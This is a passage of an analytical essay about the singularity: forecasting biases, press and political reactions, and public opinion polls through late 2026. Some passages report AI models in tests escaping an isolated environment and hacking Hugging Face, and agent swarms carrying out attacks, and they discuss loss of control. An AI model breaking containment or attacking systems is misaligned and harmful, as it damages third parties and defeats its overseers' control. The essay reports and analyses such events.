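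The law may still hold for the predictions Maes had studied. AI Impacts notes that wishful thinking should affect forecasts of uploading more than forecasts of human-level AI, because uploading might save people from death. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, when he expects medicine to start outpacing aging. This fits the law, but it is a single, famous case.

AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for the world expect it sooner, as they would if they were predicting what they wanted. None of these studies included that check. However, some of the earliest dates from well-known forecasters today come from people who dread the result, such as Kokotajlo and Christiano. Fear can bias people too, but an explanation that counts hope and dread equally as signs of religion does not predict which group will give earlier dates.

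Armstrong and Sotala found somewhat more support for a different suspicion, that predictors always place AI 15 to 25 years away. This is close enough to make their work seem important, and far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire. Of the 95 predictions, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. One of the paper's main conclusions was that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers. But Grace found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

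The clustering at 16 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, so it still holds, and it may describe many of the forecasts people made before 2012. It doesn't describe the forecasters who now name 2027. Anyone will be able to check their predictions in little more than a year, and someone who wanted to look important without risking embarrassment would have picked a later date.

### What the origin of a belief can show

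Yudkowsky replied to Horgan that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe them, and his reply applies to all of these explanations. A believer's motives affect only how far the believer's word can be trusted. Customers learn nothing about the weather from an umbrella seller who predicts rain every morning, but his forecasts are no reason to expect sunshine.

The believers' motives matter more when they ask others to take more on trust. Anthropic benefits from the fame of the Riemann proof, but its motives don't affect whether the proof is correct, because a computer has checked every line. Its motives matter much more when it removes most of the evidence that METR found useful and outsiders have to decide how far to believe the rest. For the same reason, the claim that Kurzweil is afraid of dying is somewhat relevant to how far to trust his dates, but not to the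 value of r.

Pressure and wishful thinking also explain some of the disbelief. An academic who takes the subject seriously risks ridicule, and a company researcher interviewed thought that academics might lose funding as well. The Chinese professor expected companies to need far fewer researchers once AI could do the work. "You become irrelevant," he said, and nobody wants to believe that about themselves. That may partly explain why AI researchers so often name their own field among the last that machines will take over. But some of the disbelief is justified, since the broken promises that made academics sceptical really happened.

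An outsider can allow for the pressures on company researchers and academics without ignoring what either group says. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of company researchers would say an explosion is coming if it were, and 80 per cent would say so even if it weren't. For academics, who have less to gain from the claim and more to lose by making it, the figures might be 60 and 20 per cent. An outsider who starts by giving an explosion a 20 per cent chance should raise that to about 23 per cent after hearing one company researcher predict it, or about 43 per cent after hearing one academic do so. If the person says no explosion is coming, the estimate should fall to about 6 per cent for a company researcher and 11 per cent for an academic.

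| Speaker | Says an explosion is coming | Says it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company researcher | 23% | 6% |
| Academic | 43% | 11% |

A company researcher's stated belief in the singularity should hardly change a reader's estimate of how likely it is, because nearly everyone at the company would express that belief whether or not it was likely. The same researcher's doubt should change the estimate a lot. An academic's belief counts for much more than a company researcher's. A second opinion from the same office should count for less than the first, since colleagues share information and influence one another.

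On this reasoning, the most useful views among the 25 are those of people who disagreed with the people around them. The professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and the company scientist expected self-improvement to be gradual. Both may be right, because AI could take over all of the research without producing an explosion if r is below 1.

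## How have the press and politicians received the idea?

Most people hear only the parts of AI researchers' reasoning that journalists pass on, and until 2023 most journalists who wrote about the singularity treated it as a curiosity or a joke. By September 2026 it was leading the news and members of the US Congress had written bills about it, although the argument had hardly changed since Good made it.

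### Curiosity and ridicule

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Vinge listed the signs he was watching for, but most of the other contributors were sceptics, and the introduction was titled "Waiting for the Rapture". Horgan's remark about an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy comes from this issue. The magazine also asked prominent technologists when they expected the singularity. Gordon Moore, whose "law" about computer chips gave Kurzweil his best-known curve, said it would never happen. Pinker wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity".

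Time put the idea on its cover in February 2011, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article was more careful than the headline. He warned readers to expect an "intellectual gag reflex" at the idea of superintelligent immortal cyborgs, and asked them to suppress it because he thought the idea deserved a sober hearing. He was describing the absurdity heuristic, which the cover was almost designed to trigger. The cover presented Kurzweil's prediction that people will overcome death but left out the idea of machines that design machines.

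Three years later, Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". It said that novelists and screenwriters nearly always skip the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a forgotten government program grows until it can think, and in *The Terminator* the military computer "got smart". The article accused people who believe in the singularity of the same evasion, because they point to the growth of computing power and assume that intelligence will follow, as Simon and Minsky had done.

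This was a reasonable complaint about the more careless believers in 2014. But the writer also insisted that building superhuman machines required understanding the brain, which nobody did, and mocked the idea that processing power alone could produce intelligence. AI companies have since made most of their progress through larger networks and more computing power, without understanding the brain.

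### What researchers found in the coverage

Examples like these may not represent the press as a whole. Computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied coverage more systematically in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They took every New York Times article from January 1986 to June 2016, picked out the paragraphs about AI, and paid online workers to judge how optimistic or pessimistic each one was and which hopes and fears it contained.

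The study found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009, and that optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage by two or three to one throughout the thirty years it covered. The fear of losing control of AI was still uncommon, but its share of AI coverage had more than tripled since the 1980s. This increase came well before ChatGPT. The study is limited because it covers a single leading newspaper and AI in general rather than the singularity, and a paragraph about loss of control might quote an expert or review a film.

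Luke Goode, who studies media at the University of Auckland, begins with films. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) interprets a selection of stories without counting anything. He finds the same plot in most popular fiction about AI since the 1920s, in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Journalists borrow this plot freely. Some use Skynet, the computer from *The Terminator*, to make a danger vivid, and others to make worried people look silly.

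Goode calls the singularity a myth, by which he means a story that people retell because it gives shape to their hopes and fears, whether or not it is true. He objects mainly to its air of inevitability. Kurzweil promises paradise and others warn of extinction, but both tell the public that superintelligence is coming and that people can only prepare for it. The story is also about "humans" in general, which diverts attention from which humans will own the machines. Goode doesn't want journalists to drop the story, because few people will follow a technical subject without one. He would rather they used it to raise questions about ownership and control.

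### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, but no laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

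The letters made no new argument, but the signatories included two of the three people who had won the Turing Award for the underlying technology, along with the executives selling it. Reporters could therefore no longer present the idea as a hobby of Kurzweil's admirers.

The change took a while to reach politics. On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News told the White House press secretary that, according to an essay by Yudkowsky, everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. The reporters in the room laughed. That November, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

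Reporters were also unsure what tone to take. In June 2023, Axios wrote in *The singularity is here, again* that the idea was "having a new moment", then rated the threat "Minimal". One sound reason it gave was that experts who couldn't say where AI would be in a month could hardly predict when the singularity would arrive. It also argued that a superintelligent machine might need quantum computers or fusion power, which were years away, though nothing AI has achieved since then has needed either.

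In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued that AI companies would have a strong motive to exploit doubt about superintelligence if governments threatened to regulate them. Tobacco companies had funded efforts to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and oil companies had done the same with climate change. Baum thought that doubt about superintelligence was mostly honest when he wrote. He expected the tactic to work unusually well because the subject is uncertain and sincere sceptics are easy to find.

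Baum expected the heads of the largest companies to play down fears about AI, but they publicly endorsed them, and critics accused them of using belief in the danger as a political tool. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also describes industry figures with ties to the White House who are less worried about the end of the world and oppose "unnecessary guardrails", which is much closer to what Baum expected.

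### A scenario and a book

"AI 2027", a month-by-month story that forecasts AI progress and revenue, appeared in April 2025. The New York Times covered it on the day of release and quoted a sceptic, Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI, who did not think it was based on scientific evidence. In May, Vice President JD Vance told Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

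In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training them, and so can't choose what goals the systems end up with. They think a superintelligence would probably have goals with no place for people, and would use the Earth's resources to achieve them. They call for an international treaty to stop the work.

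Reviewers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's book made a real argument. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian thought it admirably clear, though he found its conclusions hard to accept. Adam Becker, who had attacked Kurzweil's milestones, reviewed it for The Atlantic under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". He objected that Yudkowsky and Soares made no scientific case for their claims. He also objected that they helped the companies they wanted to stop by treating superintelligence as a real prospect, though this doesn't bear on whether the book is right.

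### From July to September 2026

By early 2026 the warnings were coming faster. In February, *Is AI's authoritarianism a bigger threat than Trump's?* (Bunch, 2026), a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described a "flood of essays" about the new models. The most widely read was by Matt Shumer, an AI executive who said he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. These essays were mostly about work, and readers could take them as ordinary industry news.

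In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was testing two models in what was meant to be an isolated environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own systems had carried out hacks. In the same month more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

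On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days more than 25 million people had seen the post.

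Coxon's case was more moderate than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. He also said that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

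Then Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems share human aims, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Employees had said such things anonymously for years, but Hubinger gave his name while still in his job. In a follow-up reported in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he said that current models posed a low risk and that he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". The public was therefore frightened that week by Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, though headlines seldom mentioned it.

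On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." A room full of political reporters had laughed at much the same claim three and a half years earlier.

The heads of the companies gave warnings too. Before Coxon resigned, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told G20 officials that things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and wrote that building the technology "too fast is reckless", though he thought not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. OpenAI paused training of one powerful model. By the end of the month, reporters had seen a leaked copy of the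 prospectus Anthropic was preparing for investors, in which the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity".

Foreign papers took up the story within days. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a Russian round-up of the world's press, found that commentators no longer disputed that there was a problem, though some still suspected the companies' motives. A writer for Der Spiegel admitted that six months earlier he would probably have called such warnings scaremongering for publicity. He changed his mind because swarms of AI agents had since carried out illegal attacks that nobody controlled.

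His reason was a common one. It also explains why a junior researcher caused a panic by repeating what famous people had been saying for a decade, which had puzzled the critics. By September readers had an incident to connect with the warning. A model had broken into another company's computers, and this was the main reason the press began to take the singularity seriously. The break-in showed that the model's makers couldn't reliably contain it, which matters a great deal if superintelligence is coming. But it revealed very little about r, the returns to AI research that determine whether an explosion will happen.

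### What critics said about the coverage

Some of the old ridicule survived. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) called the warnings a moral panic about "problems they made up in their own heads". The journalist Karl Bode was nearly as scornful in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). He objected that reporters had portrayed a man who had spent four months at Anthropic and offered no evidence as a brave whistleblower. In his view, the panic helped companies exaggerate their products and distracted the public from corruption, pollution and lost jobs.

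Bode is right that Coxon's word proves little by itself. But he says the press had told the public that software was conscious, and Wonkette mocks Coxon for believing it. In the posts that started the panic, Coxon and Hubinger wrote about what future systems would be able to do and whether anyone could control them, and did not claim that software was conscious. Bode and Wonkette seem to have mistaken the posts' claims for the plot that Goode describes, in which the machine becomes conscious and then rebels.

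Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, blames reporters' choice of words for this kind of confusion. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes her complaining about talk of "rogue agents" that escape from cages and scheme together. She says the people who failed to build safe tests are to blame. The newspaper's columnist adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to find out what would happen. CBS News reported that a model had hacked Hugging Face "on its own". The two accounts are compatible, because people removed the safeguards and the models then did something nobody had told them to do.

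Timnit Gebru, who studies the social effects of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), the Japanese edition of an opinion article for MIT Technology Review. They argue that talk of runaway models blames the product for what the company did, and that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked. Their argument about responsibility is good, and it holds however capable the models are. The originality of the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute. The Los Angeles Times reports that a mathematician who had worked on the problem with help from an OpenAI system essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied it, but could not rule out that data from his group's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

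The science writer Philip Ball focused on whom journalists treat as an expert. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he is dismayed that so few reporters asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know what they claimed. Most assumed that people who build a technology must understand where it leads. Bender similarly says that editors either ignore her side's views or put them in what she calls the "sceptics box".

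Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, says that numerical forecasts of extinction look like measurements but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had studied whether AI could wipe people out through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out any of the three, but found that all would be very hard to carry out. This is a serious objection to Hubinger's 10 per cent but not to an intelligence explosion, since a person could accept everything Vermeer says and still expect superintelligence by 2030. Much of September's coverage treated the two claims as one, so that evidence against extinction looked like evidence against the singularity.

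Other critics worried that talk of apocalypse was crowding out other subjects. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves no room to discuss data centres or AI in war. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) adds that the panic also made technology reporters look more important. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". That criticism was fair, because reporters told the public what insiders feared and what critics thought of the insiders, but seldom explained why anyone expects a machine to improve itself.

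### Politicians respond

In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress switch off models that threaten the public. In August Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote to the heads of the AI companies asking them to pause, and then introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The ban would last only until a federal regulator had set safety rules, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as permanent. The bill also urges the government to seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

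The week Coxon resigned, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that create a system of independent auditors for AI. Bode predicted that the panic would lead to no regulation in the public interest. That prediction was too pessimistic about California, though neither of the federal bills had passed.

President Trump rejected the premise of Sanders's bill. In a post on his social network, he called the fear that a superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax (summarised in Drudge Retort, *Trump Vows to Form 'AI Force'*, 20 September 2026). Baum had warned that politicians and companies might treat superintelligence as they had treated climate change, and Coxon soon compared the two himself. He told Fox News that he agreed with Trump that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming, and that Trump might be the right person to make a deal with China on AI. Neither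 man's remarks show that a company was paying to spread doubt, which would be the hardest part of Baum's warning to detect.

On 29 September, nine days after that report, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" where they had said "artificial intelligence", though the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that it left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Official language now applies the term even to simple AI programs, such as one that sorts the post, so the government has no separate word for what Sanders wants to ban.

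Some politicians have taken up the idea without using the word "singularity". In early October Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, spoke at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI researchers, officials and activists, and called for a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, reports that slowing AI down had become a much more mainstream position in the past year, and that news of the Hugging Face incident had reached people far outside the industry. He also reports that Khanna's ban would be hard to apply, because AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes suggests them, so there is no obvious point at which a company would start to break the law. One panellist suggested letting companies use a model for their own research only after it had been public for some months, which would slow recursive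 self-improvement without anyone having to define it.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, which is the mechanism Good described. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks, but he did not announce a law.

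If a politician's proposal would make no sense in a world where AI never surpassed people or improved itself, that suggests the politician takes the singularity seriously.

| Proposal or act | "Superintelligence" in its name | Would make sense without a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's ban | Yes | No |
| Khanna's temporary ban | No | No |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact | No | Partly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes |
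| California's auditing laws | No | Yes |
| White House accord and executive order | Yes | Yes |

A measure's name is a poor guide to whether its supporters take the singularity seriously. The auditing laws and the Kill Switch Act may be good policy, but a legislator who thinks the singularity is nonsense could vote for both because of the hacking alone. The White House used the subject's most dramatic word for commitments that would suit any powerful software. By contrast, Sanders and Khanna have proposed measures that would be pointless if Good was wrong.

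The same test works on company heads, who risk little by issuing warnings. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the catastrophes that advanced AI might bring, and he estimated that such AI was one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* pointed out that he still wanted governments to start with transparency laws and add stricter rules later. California did not pass even a light transparency law until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Someone who believed Amodei's dates would have asked for stricter rules from the start. By September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown, which fits his dates much better, though Anthropic was preparing to go public at the same time.

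## What does the public believe, and what does it want done?

The politicians who called for limits on AI in the autumn of 2026 held views close to those of their voters. In polls that September, most people in the United States and five other Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But people can fear AI without expecting a singularity, and pollsters hardly ever ask about the singularity by name. Public opinion about it therefore has to be inferred from questions about superintelligence, loss of control and extinction.

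### Do people expect machines to overtake them?

A few surveys have asked the public about ideas close to the singularity. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, which published the questionnaire as GovAI's *Appendix B*. They asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically important work better than a typical person. The median answer was a 54 per cent chance by 2028. Two years earlier, AI researchers had given even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. That is a stricter standard, but the difference is unlikely to account for a gap of more than thirty years.

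Later surveys found similar views. In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 67 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey tracks American attitudes to AI and its moral status. In 2023 its median respondent expected sentient AI in five years, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Android Central reported that most of the 1,770 adults polled by Yahoo and YouGov in October 2025 expected AI to surpass ordinary people's abilities.

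Taken literally, these answers mean that the public accepted the first two of Chalmers's premises before most researchers did. I doubt that many people had thought the premises through. Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts found that the general public was among the groups that most underestimated AI's recent progress, which is odd for people who expect machines to overtake them within a few years. Many people also have a low opinion of current AI. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist in a survey that ended on 1 June 2026, a few weeks after an OpenAI model had refuted Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture. Among those aged 45 and over, 47 per cent thought AI worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and only 14 per cent thought it better.

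Gallup asked Americans whether AI is just the next technological advance or a new kind of threat, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's question. Respondents split almost evenly, but 71 per cent of those who used generative AI every day called it just another advance. Daily use may make AI seem ordinary, or people who already think it ordinary may be more willing to use it.

### The autumn polls

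The most widely quoted poll came out about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The London firm Public First conducted it for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, and 72news.ru gives the total sample as 12,407 adults in six countries. Respondents chose from a list of statements about whether AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that, of the 2,064 Americans surveyed, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Together they make up the 63 per cent in the headlines. Another 15 per cent saw a very small risk, and 7 per cent saw none.

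*Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction* (Loupia, 2026) gives the French figure as 62.3 per cent. Britain and Canada were also close to two thirds, while Germany and Spain were clearly lower but still above half. Americans were more fatalistic than most. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that an average of 12 per cent across the six countries thought destruction almost certain.

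Public First also asked whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue to gain significant benefits. In every country surveyed, more people favored pausing than continuing.

| Country | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 51% | 30–40% |
| Canada | 50% | 30–40% |
| France | 48% | 30–40% |
| United States | 48% | 31% |
| Germany | 45% | 30–40% |
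| Spain | 45–51% | 40% |

(The ranges are the lowest and highest results across the six countries.)

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 per cent of them very concerned. But 52 per cent of adults worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves. So the 73 per cent must include many people whose main worry isn't a superintelligence.

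The closest thing to a direct question about control came from Russia. From 3 to 6 November, the science website Naked Science and the polling agency Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda, 18 per cent said the fears were definitely justified, 41 per cent said probably justified, and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. The newspaper gives the total for "justified" as over 60 per cent, but its figures add up to 59.

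### Why the figures differ

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is much higher than the 41 per cent of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. If people answered consistently, the YouGov figure should be the higher one, because "a technology" includes AI. YouGov asked earlier, before the September alarm, but the difference in wording probably matters more. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, which may never do any harm, while YouGov asked about the end itself. Being concerned about an outcome also doesn't mean thinking it likely. A parent can reasonably be very concerned about a disease that strikes one child in ten thousand.

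Labels such as "moderate" and "likely" cause a similar problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe's questionnaire labels anything between 5 and 20 per cent "unlikely". On Politico's list, someone with the same belief would surely choose "moderate" or "significant" and join the 63 per cent. Politico also offered nothing between a moderate risk and a very small one, so a person who thought the chance was 3 per cent, which is alarming for extinction but tiny for most other purposes, had to round up or down.

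This helps to explain why a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier produced a much lower number. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. "Likely" usually means a chance of more than half, so both polls could be right if many people put the chance between 5 and 50 per cent.

Even numerical estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Others saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, and then gave odds of one in some number. Their median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

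The lower figure is not a reliable measure of what people believe, because most people probably have no number in mind until someone asks for one, and their answer then depends on the format of the question. People tend to fill a blank space for a percentage with a whole number, and 5 is a natural way to write "not much", while those shown a list of one-in-a-million accidents tend to think in millions. The same experiment gives some reason to distrust the researchers' median of 10 per cent, though people who work with probabilities may be less influenced by the format.

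Poll results also depend heavily on whether people can avoid taking a side. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 Americans in the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 per cent thought it was having a positive one, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. Ipsos asked a similar question for ABC News and The Washington Post a month later. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, which leaves almost nobody undecided.

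The "bad" share is 18 points higher in the second poll than in the first, and the "good" share is 31 points higher. The questions weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that people with no firm opinion lean towards AI when they have to choose. Either poll would mislead by itself, because critics outnumber supporters by more than three to one in the first, while the country is fairly evenly divided in the second.

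### How often do people think about it?

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom name AI as one of their most important issues. In the poll of 3,008 voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, but about 25 per cent thought so and still left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2 points are about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who named AI.

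This could mean that their answers were not serious, that voters name issues on which they think a candidate might act, or that they push the thought away. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues that warnings of extinction are a poor way to win public support for regulation, emphasises the last explanation, because people tend to avoid reminders of their own death. Rethink Priorities had likewise estimated in 2023 that 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and that only 4 per cent thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war.

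AI does come up more often when the question is about the future. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that Public First had polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. In December 2025 a Russian television channel asked 1,600 people to say in their own words which scientific developments alarmed them. Rambler reports that 27 per cent mentioned AI, up 12 points in a year, while weapons came next with 4 per cent. However, the researchers counted lost jobs and enslavement by robots in the same category, so the figure doesn't show how many people had a superintelligence in mind.

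### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Older polls suggest that these fears predate the September panic. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that a clear majority already believed AI could threaten civilisation. About seven weeks earlier, White House reporters had laughed at the idea.

The table includes only questions that the same pollster asked more than once, because comparing polls by different firms is risky for the reasons above. The figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Gallup (2026), Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac.

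| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat to humanity (Canada, Research Co.) | 46% in September 2023 | 50% in September 2025 |
| Very or extremely worried about AI (US voters, Fox News) | 56% in 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (US liberals, YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
| The same (US conservatives, YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |
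| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (US, Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (US, Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (US, Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

The figures in the last two rows barely change, even though they cover the weeks when warnings of extinction led the news. Quinnipiac's figure had risen from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, months before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Opinion about the speed of development was just as steady. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another pollster, AP-NORC, found 64 per cent in late September.

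It seems that journalists and politicians shifted a lot in September while the public shifted very little, because most people were already uneasy. The evidence is incomplete, since poll questions about daily life and society might not detect a sudden fear of extinction, and I know of no pollster who asked the same question about human survival both just before and just after Coxon's resignation.

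### Party, age and country

Liberals' views changed the most in the table, while conservatives' stayed the same. In 2023, conservatives were, if anything, more worried than liberals. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, 70 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened civilisation, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's voters, Business Insider reported. In Politico's 2026 poll, 61 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters and 72 per cent of Kamala Harris's chose one of the three gravest answers.

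Conservatives and liberals had seen the same models improve and read about the same hacks, so if this evidence had been driving opinion, both groups should have moved at least a little. More likely, voters took cues from politicians, since Trump wants fast development and many of its loudest opponents are on the left. Even so, more of Trump's voters in the same poll wanted a pause (44 per cent) than wanted development to continue (40 per cent), and 17 per cent of each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

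Young Americans are more worried about AI than older ones, although they use it more. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives AP-NORC's figures as 70 per cent of people under 30 and 60 per cent of those aged 60 or over. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53 per cent of adults under 30 viewed AI negatively, compared with 32 per cent of those over 65.

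Lack of experience with AI, a common explanation of the autumn polls, may not fully account for them. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, argued in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* that most people had heard frightening stories about AI but had not felt its benefits, and that their fear would ease with experience. He pointed out that in five of the six countries at least a third of people rarely or never used AI. Annenberg's figures partly support him, since 34 per cent of heavy users were negative compared with 46 per cent of non-users. But if experience alone reassured people, the young should be the calmest age group, and in America they are the most hostile. They may fear for their careers, since they have the most years of work ahead of them.

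In Russia the age pattern is reversed, with 49 per cent of people under 30 thinking fears of losing control justified, compared with 68 per cent of those over 60. Russians have also become less likely to see AI as superhuman. In a survey of 2,500 people reported by Gazeta.Ru in May 2026, 12.7 per cent regarded AI as a "supermind", down from 21.1 per cent two years earlier, while 57 per cent thought of it mainly as a tool for analysing information and solving problems. Over the same period the share who used AI rose from 27 to 44 per cent. Evidently many people can regard AI as a tool and still think it might get out of control.

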